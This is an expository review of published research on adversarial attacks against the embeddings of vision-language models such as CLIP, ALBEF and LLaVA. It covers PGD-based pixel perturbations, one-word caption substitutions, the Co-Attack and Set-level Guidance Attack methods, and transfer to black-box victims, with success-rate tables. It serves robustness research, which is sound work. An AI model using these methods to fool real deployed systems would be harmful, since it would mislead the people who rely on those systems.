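# Adversarial attacks on the embeddings of vision-language models: the evidence and what it supports

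## How an attack on embeddings works

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together, for instance to find the photograph that fits a caption or to answer a question about a picture. Its first stage, the vision encoder, turns an image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers), called embeddings or latent representations. The later stages work from these vectors rather than from the pixels. An attacker can make small, calculated changes to an image that shift its embeddings, so that the later stages work from a wrong representation of the picture.

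In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) wrote that attacks on embeddings are "generally highly effective" against large vision-language models (LVLMs), which answer in text. They inferred from this that robot models built on LVLMs probably have the same weakness, and cited five studies in support.

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) perturbed image and text together in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked on transferring attacks from one model to another in *Set-level Guidance Attack*. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried to make models describe scenes that were not in the picture in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) matched images and sounds to arbitrary texts in *Adversarial Illusions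 in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (which Xu and colleagues cite as Bagdasaryan et al., 2024). Zhang et al. (2025) trained a network to generate the adversarial noise. These studies attacked different kinds of model, some of which contain no large language model.

### Three kinds of model

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs share one space. A picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should land close together there. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

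$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

Radford and colleagues produced this arrangement by contrastive training on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, N² numbers in all. Training raises the N similarities of true pairs and lowers the rest. If s_ij stands for the cosine between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

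$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

and a matching term runs the other way, from each caption to all the images. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with everything else, sets how sharply the loss separates near matches. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, one step compares about 1.07 billion pairings, of which 32,768 are real.

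CLIP compares image and text embeddings with no further stage. It classifies an image by picking the class name whose embedding is nearest to the image's. To search a collection of photographs with a sentence, it ranks them by the cosine similarity between each photograph's embedding and the sentence's. An attacker who moves an image's embedding relative to the text embeddings therefore changes the ranking directly. Zhang, Yi and Sang call models of this design *aligned*.

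Most of the models relevant here use a vision transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a patch token), and adds one extra vector (the class token) that doesn't correspond to any square. Many layers then update each vector using information from the others. After the last layer, the class token serves as a summary of the whole picture, and each square still has its own patch token. The versions of CLIP with a vision transformer use the class token to compare images with text. Other versions use a convolutional network, which doesn't divide the picture into these tokens.

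A *fused* model adds a third encoder on top of the first two. In ALBEF, the model presented in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), a 12-layer vision transformer encodes the image and a 6-layer transformer encodes the text. A linear map reduces each encoder's class token to 256 numbers, and contrastive training brings the two results together. A 6-layer multimodal encoder then combines the image and text by cross-attention, which updates each word's vector with information from the image vectors. Li and colleagues trained this third encoder to fill in missing words and to judge whether an image and a caption match.

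When ALBEF searches for images, it shortlists them by the similarity of the separate image and text embeddings, then ranks the shortlist with the multimodal encoder. An attacker can target the image embedding before fusion or the combined embedding after it.

The third design is the LVLM. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. Between the two they put a projector, which in this first version is a single matrix:

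$$H = W\cdot Z,$$

where Z holds the vectors from the encoder and H the same vectors converted to the size of the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives H and the user's words as one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a LLaVA that cuts the image into 576 squares, so a picture takes up as much of the input as 576 pieces of text.

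Those 576 vectors are patch tokens. LVLMs typically leave out the class token at this point, as Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *VEAttack*, a later study that attacks only the vision encoder. An attack that shifts CLIP's class token therefore affects LLaVA only to the extent that it also shifts the patch tokens. The same attack on CLIP's embedding can affect an aligned model directly but an LVLM only indirectly. Xu and colleagues make their claim about LVLMs, whereas Zhang, Yi and Sang ran their experiments on CLIP, ALBEF and TCL (another fused model).

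### From a wrong label to a moved vector

The standard attack on an image classifier needs a correct answer to work against. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a search for the worst permitted change δ to an image x with the label y:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

L is the loss, which is high when the classifier with weights θ gives the label y little probability. The condition under the max sign is the perturbation budget, which limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value change by up to eight steps. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and usually almost all of them do. For text, the budget limits how many words can change, for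 example to one replaced word per caption.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to carry out the search. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back whatever now exceeds the budget, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

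Π cuts the perturbation back to the allowed size. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image and nearly always reached about the same final loss, which is why PGD became the default. They tested it on digits and small photographs, using a loss based on class labels.

An embedding-space attack keeps the budget and the search and replaces only L. Let f(x) be the embedding of the clean image. An untargeted attack, which aims to make the model wrong in any way at all, drives the new embedding away from the old one:

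$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

A targeted attack picks a destination e\* and drives the embedding towards it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,e^{*}\big).$$

The target can be the embedding of another picture or, in an aligned model, of a sentence, since sentences and pictures share a space. The untargeted search, unlike the targeted one, can't start at δ = 0. The cosine there is exactly 1, its maximum, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Starting from a random point inside the budget avoids the problem.

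Attacks measure distance in different ways. Mei and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between clean and disturbed patch tokens. Zhang, Yi and Sang maximise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and disturbed embeddings, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Attacks also use different reference points. Lu and colleagues push an image away from the embeddings of several captions that match it, so their method needs captions but no task label.

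The idea predates CLIP. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues on ordinary image classifiers. The attack altered a source image until its activations in a chosen hidden layer resembled those of a second image, and it did not need a target label.

Zhang, Yi and Sang dropped the label because many vision-language tasks have no class labels. In image-text retrieval, the right answer to a picture is a sentence from a collection, so there is no fixed list of classes over which to compute the usual loss. The encoder's output for the clean image is available as a reference in any task.

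The calculation also doesn't depend on what comes after the encoder. Zhang, Jha and colleagues describe a typical system in two steps, e = θ(x) and then y = φ(e). Here θ is the encoder and φ is whatever uses the embedding, such as a classifier, a search engine or a text generator. The attacker's formula includes θ but not φ, so the attacker can use the same altered picture on any of these, including one built after the picture was altered.

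This generality makes the result less certain. Where a label attack optimises directly for a wrong answer, an embedding attack optimises for a change in the embedding, and even a large change may be in directions that hardly affect φ's output. Even in a targeted attack, a disturbed image whose embedding is close to that of "a sports car" proves little until somebody checks what φ then produces. Zhang, Jha and colleagues make this point when criticising earlier work, and it applies to any success rate measured only on the embedding.

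### Changing the input and changing the vector

"Perturbing representations" can mean altering an embedding directly or altering an input so that its embedding changes. Zhang, Yi and Sang distinguish the *perturbed object*, which the attacker alters, from the *attack target*, which the alteration is meant to disturb. In all five studies, the perturbed object is an input (pixels, sound or words) and the attack target is the embedding, which changes only because the encoder computes it from the altered input.

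*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes VILLA, a training method that adds noise directly to the feature vectors an object detector has extracted from regions of an image, or to the vectors that represent words. An inner search finds the noise that most raises the model's loss, and the model then learns to give the right answer despite it. Gan and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on clean inputs, not to build an attack. With VILLA, the model UNITER-large's score on a visual question answering test rose from 74.02 to 74.87.

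Changing an image's pixels to shift its embedding and changing the embedding directly share most of their mathematics, including PGD and a limit on the size of the change, but results for one do not carry over to the other. An attacker who can only upload a picture or hold it up to a camera cannot alter a vector inside the network. An attack on pixels can also reach only the embeddings of images within that limit, whereas adding noise to a vector may produce one that matches no image at all. A model might therefore fail badly under noise in its features and still be hard to fool with pictures.

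### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of changing each pixel by only eight steps in 255 to the number of pixels. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n, so the same ε has a larger effect on a larger image.

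An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which we scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding is simply a weighted sum of them, and that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker adds 8/255 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Each value contributes about 0.00003 to the sum, always in the same direction, and the coordinate shifts by

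$$150{,}528\times 0.001\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 4.72.$$

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and one standard deviation is √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.012. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet the coordinated change has an effect almost 400 times as large. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture's content, the coordinate of the clean image has a standard deviation of at most 0.39 around zero. The shift from random noise would be too small to notice against that variation, while the coordinated shift would be much larger than it.

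Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap between random noise and coordinated, adversarial noise in a network trained to read handwritten digits. Without any special training, the network misread 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training on images with random noise of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%.

But real encoders are not linear. A vision transformer passes the image through many layers that rescale and recombine the vectors in ways that depend on the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network behaves linearly, and found that they did not. The network's linear behavior also changed more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The paper presents this as a refutation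 of the linear explanation. The arithmetic above therefore shows only how many tiny changes *can* add up, and 4.72 is not an estimate for CLIP. The network's nonlinearity is also a reason for PGD to recompute the gradient at each step.

### What the attacker can see

All of these calculations require gradients, and computing them requires the network's weights. An attacker with white-box access can read the whole model, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, as any customer of a commercial service can. Grey-box access lies in between. Mei and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has the vision encoder's weights but knows nothing about the projector, the language model or the user's question.

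Papers use "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Zhang, Jha and colleagues use "white-box" for a setting in which the attacker has access to the encoder but not the downstream task, which Mei and colleagues would call grey-box. The first paper's white-box figures therefore describe a different situation from white-box figures for an attack through an entire LVLM.

An attacker without the victim model's weights can compute the altered image on an open model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. In a simple test by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary digit-reading network misread 89.4% of the altered images computed on it and 40.9% of those computed on an adversarially trained network. Similar architecture doesn't guarantee transfer, since Lu and colleagues found that the success rate dropped significantly when they moved examples from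 ALBEF to TCL, which has the same design.

The other method is to query the victim model. Zhao and colleagues make many versions of an image, each with a small random change, submit them to the victim, and measure how close each reply is to the text they want. They estimate the gradient by averaging the changes, each weighted by how much it improved the reply. This takes many queries, so attackers often combine the two methods by starting with an image that already partly works on a surrogate.

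An attacker's access in practice depends a good deal on where the victim's encoder came from. Training an encoder is expensive, and many developers use an existing one. Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights. Liu and colleagues kept the CLIP encoder frozen through both stages of LLaVA's training, changing only the projector and the language model. The experiments in *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, still use a frozen CLIP encoder for LLaVA, with a two-layer projector in place of the original single matrix.

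When a vision-language model uses a public encoder unchanged, anyone can compute the same embeddings from the public file. An attacker can therefore measure exactly how far an altered picture moves its embeddings without access to the finished system, but doesn't know how the projector and the language model will respond. Mei and colleagues point out that a white-box attack on an LVLM has to produce a separate image for captioning, question answering and every further task, while an attack on the encoder produces one image for all of them. If the developer retrains the encoder or keeps its weights secret, the attacker can no longer compute the embeddings exactly and has to rely on surrogates and queries.

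## Zhang et al. 2022: disrupting image and text representations together (Co-Attack)

In the earliest of the five studies, Zhang and colleagues attacked embeddings because retrieval has no class labels. Previous attacks on systems that handle images and text had typically altered only one of the two, and had mainly targeted tasks with a fixed list of answers.

But a fused model such as ALBEF computes several embeddings. It wasn't obvious which one an attacker should target, or whether altering the caption as well as the picture would help.

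### Twelve ways to attack a fused model

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter the image, the text or both. The attack could target either the separate embeddings from the image and text encoders or the joint embedding from the multimodal encoder. For each, it could target the class token alone or all the tokens. Three choices of input and four of target make twelve settings. CLIP has no joint embedding and its convolutional version has no class token, so for CLIP they varied only the input.

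Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and one with a convolutional network (ResNet-101). None of these models contains a large language model. The tasks require a model to rank items, choose one of three labels or pick out a region of a picture, but not to write an answer. The study supports Xu and colleagues' claim about LVLMs only if an LVLM's vision encoder is similarly vulnerable and the damage persists through the LVLM's later stages, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

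The image attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 2/255. In the text, the attacker could replace one word. The researchers used BERT-Attack, in which a language model trained to fill in blanks proposes substitutes that suit the context (ten of them here). They chose the rewording that moved the text embedding furthest:

$$t'=\arg\max_{\tilde t}\ \|g(\tilde t)-g(t)\|.$$

Here g(t) is the embedding of the original sentence t, and t̃ ranges over the permitted rewordings. An attack on the joint embedding replaces g with the multimodal encoder's output. The setting was white-box throughout.

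### What the success rate measures

R@1, or recall at 1, is the share of searches in which a correct item comes first. In image-to-text retrieval on the Flickr30K test set, each of 1,000 photographs is a query, and the model ranks the captions. Each photograph has five correct captions, and ranking any of them first counts as a success. R@5 and R@10 require only that a correct caption appear among the first five or ten. An attack on R@1 succeeds when it leaves no correct caption in first place.

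Zhang and colleagues do not say what they divide by to get their success rate, but the rate seems to be the share of all searches that succeeded before the attack and failed after it. Their image-to-text rates on Flickr30K are all whole tenths of a percent, as one would expect if they divided by all 1,000 photographs. On the convolutional CLIP, the image-only attack scores 63.3% at R@1 and 65.6% at R@5. The rate could not be higher at R@5 if it counted every failed search, because a photograph with no correct caption in the first five also has none in first place. If the rate does leave out searches that failed before the attack, it cannot exceed the model's recall on clean images, and a model that was often wrong to begin with can look more robust than it is.

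This affects Zhang et al.'s conclusion that the different training of ALBEF and CLIP has no significant effect on robustness. When they altered both inputs and targeted the separate class tokens, they reported attack success rates of 64.8% on ALBEF and 64.0% on CLIP with the vision transformer. Lu and colleagues later ran a similar attack and reported 65.69% and 79.75%. Lu and colleagues used a different step size, but they probably also counted only searches that the model got right before the attack, since their rates are not whole tenths of a percent. On that measure, CLIP is clearly weaker. Both studies do support the finding that CLIP is more robust with a vision transformer than with a convolutional network.

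### Which embedding to attack

The second task in the table below is visual entailment, in which the model decides whether a picture entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Zhang and colleagues kept only the test pairs whose correct label is entailment, so an attack succeeds if it changes the answer to either of the other labels. The figures are attack success rates on ALBEF, in percent, and those for retrieval are image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K.

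| Target of the attack | Retrieval, text altered | Retrieval, image altered | Retrieval, both altered | Entailment, text altered | Entailment, image altered | Entailment, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate embeddings, class token | 10.1 | 48.7 | 64.8 | 26.65 | 25.52 | 38.99 |
| Separate embeddings, all tokens | 7.3 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 20.74 | 31.78 | 39.53 |
| Joint embedding, class token | 13.7 | 20.5 | 35.9 | 34.36 | 39.51 | 50.90 |
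| Joint embedding, all tokens | 7.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 33.17 | 42.28 | 52.72 |

In retrieval, most of the attack's success comes from changing the image. Disturbing all the tokens of the image's separate embedding gives a success rate of 59.2%, and also changing a word in the caption adds about seven points. In entailment, the image and text contribute more equally. Altering both works better than altering either alone in every row, for both tasks.

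In retrieval, disturbing all the image tokens works better than disturbing the class token alone (59.2% against 48.7%). A likely reason is that ALBEF uses the class token to pick a shortlist, but the multimodal encoder that then ranks the shortlist uses all the image vectors. For text, attacking the class token alone works better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to that token carrying the meaning of the whole sentence. They present the advantage of attacking all the image tokens as general, but their own results contradict this for TCL on entailment, where the image attack reached 29.78% on the class token and only 18.98% on all the tokens. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture, so the best target evidently depends on training as well. Later work examined the same choice of tokens in LVLMs.

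Whether it is more effective to attack the separate or the joint embedding depends on how the model produces its answer. In retrieval, if the image's separate embedding has moved far enough, the correct captions don't make ALBEF's shortlist, and the multimodal encoder cannot restore them. When the attack alters both inputs and targets all tokens, attacking either kind of embedding gives almost the same result, 66.4% and 65.7%. Entailment involves no shortlist, and the classifier uses only the class token of the joint embedding, so a shift in the separate embeddings affects the answer only if it persists through the six layers of the multimodal encoder. On this task, attacking the separate embeddings succeeds 39.53% of the time, and attacking the joint embedding 52.72%.

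ALBEF was much harder to fool in visual grounding, where the model finds the region of a picture that a phrase describes. The strongest setting again altered both inputs and targeted the whole joint embedding. It reached between 14.0% and 22.3% on the three subsets of RefCOCO+, so the attack was not highly effective on this task at this budget.

### Making the two changes work together

In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, altering only the image changes ALBEF's answer from entailment to contradiction. When they also alter the sentence without taking the image into account, the attack fails.

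A little geometry explains how this can happen. Suppose that the image change moves the joint embedding by a vector a and the text change moves it by a vector b, with an angle β between them, and that the two movements simply add up. (In a real multimodal encoder they only roughly do.) The length of the combined movement is then given by

$$\|a+b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2+2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\cos\beta.$$

If the image and text attacks produce embedding changes a and b that are equally long and 60° apart, together they move the embedding 1.73 times as far as either would alone. At 120° they move it only as far as one would alone, and beyond 120° they move it less. Each independent attack maximises the distance from the starting point in any direction, so nothing aligns the two changes. On the entailment data, Zhang and colleagues found that the angles between independent image and text attacks ranged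 from 0° to 180°.

Co-Attack chooses the text change first and then fits the image change to it, because the image is easier to adjust. A sentence allows only a small set of substitutions, with no gradient steps between them, so it is hard to steer a word change in a particular direction. Pixel values can change gradually, so PGD can steer the image change to suit the effect of the new word.

For fused models, let m(v, t) be the joint embedding of image v and text t, and let v′ and t′ be the altered versions. With t′ fixed, the attacker solves

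$$\max_{v'}\ L\big(m(v',t'),\,m(v,t')\big)+\alpha_1\,L\big(m(v',t'),\,m(v,t)\big),$$

where L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and α₁ sets the weight of the second term. The first term measures how much the image change adds once the sentence has changed. By itself it would reward movement in any direction, including straight back towards the embedding of the original pair. The second term measures the distance from that original pair, so moving back lowers it. With this objective, most of the angles between the two changes fell below 90°.

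CLIP needs a different objective, because it has no joint embedding. With f for the image encoder and g for the text encoder, the attacker solves

$$\max_{v'}\ L\big(f(v'),\,f(v)\big)+\alpha_2\,L\big(f(v'),\,g(t')\big).$$

The first term pushes the image away from its old position, and the second pushes it away from the altered caption. In ALBEF's joint space the two changes should push in the same direction, while in CLIP's space they should move the image and the caption apart. CLIP ranks captions by their closeness to the image, so the second term acts on nearly the same quantity that determines the search results.

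Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 3. When they tried whole numbers from 0 to 5, weights from 1 to 5 gave similar results, all better than 0, so the method needs little tuning.

### How much the coordination adds

The next table compares Co-Attack with two alternatives from Zhang and colleagues: the best of four attacks that alter only the image, and an attack that alters the image and the text independently. The retrieval figures are again image-to-text R@1, for Flickr30K and the 5,000-image MSCOCO test set.

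| Model and task | Best image-only attack | Both inputs, independent | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT), Flickr30K | 58.9 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 70.2 | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 58.08 | 60.54 | 58.84 |
| ALBEF, entailment | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 |
| TCL, entailment | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 |

Coordinating the image and text attacks helps most on CLIP, where it raises the attack success rate by almost ten points at R@1. The gain is larger at R@10, where the rate rises from 52.9% to 74.9%. In many searches, the correct captions therefore dropped out of the first ten results.

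The evidence for Co-Attack is weaker on fused models. On entailment, it beats the best image-only attack by two points on ALBEF and four on TCL. It beats the independent attack on both inputs by nearly nine points on ALBEF, but that attack is a poor baseline, since the best image-only attack also beats it by almost seven. Adding an uncoordinated word change made the attack less effective than leaving the sentence alone, which shows the cancelling effect across a whole data set. In retrieval, Co-Attack beats the image-only attack by 0.4 points on Flickr30K and does slightly worse than the independent attack on MSCOCO. It reached 65.9% on MSCOCO when the researchers replaced plain PGD with SI, which computes gradients on several scaled copies of the image. The best image-only attack on ALBEF in retrieval also uses SI.

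The choice of optimiser can matter far more than coordinating the image and text attacks. In the retrieval test, two of the image-only attacks targeted embeddings and differed mainly in their optimiser. On ALBEF and Flickr30K, the one using Adam, which is normally used to train networks, reached 12.8%, while the one using PGD reached 66.1%.

### Embeddings against output scores

The entailment figures in the last table, including the 79.27% for Co-Attack on ALBEF, come from attacks on logits, the scores that the classifier gives to the three labels before it converts them into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues state that every method in the comparison attacked embeddings for retrieval but attacked the "logit-wise representation" for tasks with class labels. The paper gives no entailment figure for Co-Attack on embeddings.

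The paper reports results for the independent attack on both inputs with both objectives, but in different tables. On ALBEF, the attack succeeded on 52.72% of the entailment pairs when it targeted the joint embedding and on 70.57% when it targeted the output scores. On TCL, the figures were 49.92% and 66.46%. Targeting the output scores instead of the embedding is thus associated with a gain of about 18 points on ALBEF and about 17 on TCL, far more than coordinating the image and text attacks adds.

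Comparing results across two tables suggests that the objective caused the gain, but Zhang and colleagues did not design the experiments to test this. They report the same budget and number of steps for both sets of experiments, but switching the objective may also have changed which word the text attack replaced. The objective could plausibly explain the gain, because an attack with an embedding loss can use part of a small budget to move the embedding in ways that leave the three scores in the same order, while a loss on the scores doesn't reward that movement.

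If the inference is right, an attacker who can read the final classifier's scores should use them. An embedding loss would be the weaker choice, useful mainly when there is no fixed set of answers or the attacker can't access the final stage. The retrieval results on CLIP don't show how strong embedding attacks are in general, because CLIP, unlike an LVLM, has no later stage that could filter out part of the change in the embedding.

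Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, combine the two kinds of objective. Their attack also disturbs image features inside fused models, but it concentrates on the features that the answer depends on by weighting each one with a relevance score, computed from the model's attention and the gradients of its output. The attack needs the correct label and full white-box access.

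Co-Attack also needs that access. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, point out that it assumes access to the parameters of the model for each final task, while a realistic attacker may have only the public pre-trained version. They computed attacks on pre-trained models and tested them on versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. One of their attacks alters only the image and pushes the features in every block of the network away from their clean values. It beat Co-Attack in all 13 of their comparisons on tasks that combine images and text. On entailment with a model called OFA, it succeeded 29.19% of the time and Co-Attack 18.66%. Co-Attack was not designed for this setting, and Yin and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own. Still, the result suggests that attacking only the final embedding is unreliable when the victim's weights differ from the attacker's copy.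 Lu and colleagues found that Co-Attack also transfers poorly between separately trained models.

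## Lu et al. 2023: carrying an attack from one model to another

Lu and colleagues used Co-Attack to alter images and captions against ALBEF, then tested them on other models. In image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K, the attack's success rate at R@1 was 77.16% on ALBEF, but only 15.21% on TCL, which shares ALBEF's architecture, and 23.60% on CLIP with a vision transformer. The budgets were the same as Zhang and colleagues' (2/255 for the image, one word per caption). Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, repeated the comparison and got 69.86%, 18.65% and 29.57% on the same three models, in the same order. The exact rates depend on the implementation, but in both studies the attack succeeded less than half as often on the other models as on ALBEF.

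### How much of the transfer comes from the image

Lu and colleagues also ran Co-Attack while altering only one of the two inputs. All the examples come from ALBEF, and the figures are attack success rates in percent (image-to-text R@1).

| Altered input | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.50 | 4.64 | 7.24 |
| Text only | 9.18 | 9.38 | 20.98 |
| Both | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 |

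On ALBEF, the image change accounts for almost all of the attack's success. On TCL and CLIP, changing only the word succeeds more often than changing only the image. Adding the image change to the word change raises the success rate by about six points on TCL and less than three on CLIP.

The word change probably does not "transfer" in the usual sense. It works as well on TCL as on ALBEF, and more than twice as well on CLIP. When Lu and colleagues tested BERT-Attack by itself, the captions it altered using ALBEF succeeded on CLIP in 29.33% of cases. Captions altered using CLIP's own weights succeeded in 28.34%, so access to those weights gave no advantage. This is probably because replacing a word changes the caption's meaning for any model. Ren and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind limit how many words are replaced but not what the replacements mean. If the new caption no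 longer describes the photograph, a model should rank it lower.

An attacker who controls a picture but not the captions gets only the effect of the altered image, which is 4.64% on TCL and 7.24% on CLIP. The CLIP figure may be too high, because Lu and colleagues shrank the attacked images computed on ALBEF to fit CLIP's smaller input size, and their transfer tables have no control with unattacked images shrunk in the same way.

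### Why the altered images stop working

Lu and colleagues trace many of the failures to the four captions of each photograph that Co-Attack does not use. On ALBEF, 80.6% of the altered images no longer matched any of their five captions. But on TCL, 50.5% of these successful images matched a caption that the attack had not used, as did 40.8% on CLIP with a vision transformer.

The rankings on ALBEF are consistent with this. The attack pushed a photograph's lowest-ranked caption down to around rank 2,400, but its highest-ranked caption only to around 600. A small difference between two models' embedding spaces could bring the higher-ranked caption back to the top.

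The neglected captions can't be the whole explanation, though. Lu and colleagues also checked just the caption that Co-Attack had used. Of the images that no longer matched it on ALBEF, 40.51% also failed to match it on TCL. TCL still matched the rest to that caption, even though the attack had pushed them away from it.

### The Set-level Guidance Attack

Lu and colleagues' own method, the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), replaces the single image-caption pair with a set of captions and a set of resized images. Let v be the photograph and t₁ to t_M its captions, where M is about five. Let f_I be the image encoder and f_T the text encoder. B(v) contains every image that differs from v by no more than the pixel budget, and B(t) contains every rewording of t that changes at most one word.

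The attack first rewords each caption so that its embedding lies as far as possible from that of the clean photograph:

$$t_i'=\arg\min_{\tilde t\in B(t_i)}\cos\big(f_T(\tilde t),\,f_I(v)\big).$$

It then holds these captions fixed and uses ten steps of PGD to find one image that is far from all of them at several sizes:

$$v'=\arg\min_{\tilde v\in B(v)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\big(f_T(t_i'),\,f_I(g(\tilde v,s))\big).$$

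Here g(ṽ, s) is the candidate image ṽ resized by the factor s, and S contains the factors 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The algorithm also adds some random noise to the resized copies. Finally, the attack goes back to the original wording of a caption t and chooses a new one-word change, this time measured against the altered image:

$$t'=\arg\min_{\tilde t\in B(t)}\cos\big(f_T(\tilde t),\,f_I(v')\big).$$

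All three steps use the separate encoders, even on ALBEF, where Co-Attack targets the joint embedding.

A simplified calculation shows why a set of captions should reduce overfitting to the surrogate. Scale each caption's embedding to length 1 and write it as c + dᵢ, where c is what the five captions have in common and dᵢ is peculiar to one wording. Minimising the sum of the cosines is the same as pushing the image away from the average caption vector,

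$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(c+d_i)=c+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}d_i.$$

If the individual parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√M times as long as each one, or about 45% as long with five captions. The search direction therefore depends more on c, which presumably reflects the content of the photograph. A separately trained model may place any one wording elsewhere, but it has also learned to put all five captions near the picture, so c is more likely to carry over. The resized copies should have a similar effect on the image side, because a pattern of pixels that works only at one size adds little to the sum.

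However, the objective lowers the average similarity to the captions, so one of them can still rank first. With SGA, the share of successful images that matched one of the other captions fell from 50.5% to 28.9% on TCL, but only from 40.8% to 34.7% on CLIP.

### Transfer between ALBEF, TCL and CLIP

The next table gives Lu and colleagues' main results for two surrogates, white-box and transferred, again as image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K.

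| Surrogate and attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (ViT) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF: image only (PGD) | 52.45 | 3.06 | 8.96 | 10.34 |
| ALBEF: text only (BERT-Attack) | 11.57 | 12.64 | 29.33 | 32.69 |
| ALBEF: both, independent | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| ALBEF: Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |
| ALBEF: SGA | 97.24 | 45.42 | 33.38 | 34.93 |
| CLIP (ViT): image only (PGD) | 2.50 | 4.85 | 70.92 | 5.36 |
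| CLIP (ViT): text only (BERT-Attack) | 9.59 | 11.80 | 28.34 | 30.40 |
| CLIP (ViT): both, independent | 9.59 | 11.38 | 79.75 | 30.78 |
| CLIP (ViT): Co-Attack | 10.57 | 11.94 | 93.25 | 32.52 |
| CLIP (ViT): SGA | 13.40 | 16.23 | 99.08 | 38.76 |

SGA roughly triples Co-Attack's success rate when attacks are transferred from ALBEF to TCL, and raises it from 23.15% to 48.91% in the reverse direction. From ALBEF to CLIP, the gain over Co-Attack greatly overstates SGA's advantage, because Co-Attack does worse there than altering the captions alone. SGA beats that text-only attack by four points on CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT) and by about two on the convolutional version. In text-to-image retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP (ViT), the independent attack reaches 45.23% and SGA 44.16%, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' claim that SGA wins in every setting.

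When SGA alters only the image, images computed on ALBEF succeed against ALBEF in 90.82% of cases, TCL in 21.18% and CLIP (ViT) in 10.92%. Images computed on CLIP succeed against ALBEF in 3.86% of cases. The set-based method thus makes images transfer noticeably better between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture, but hardly at all between ALBEF and CLIP.

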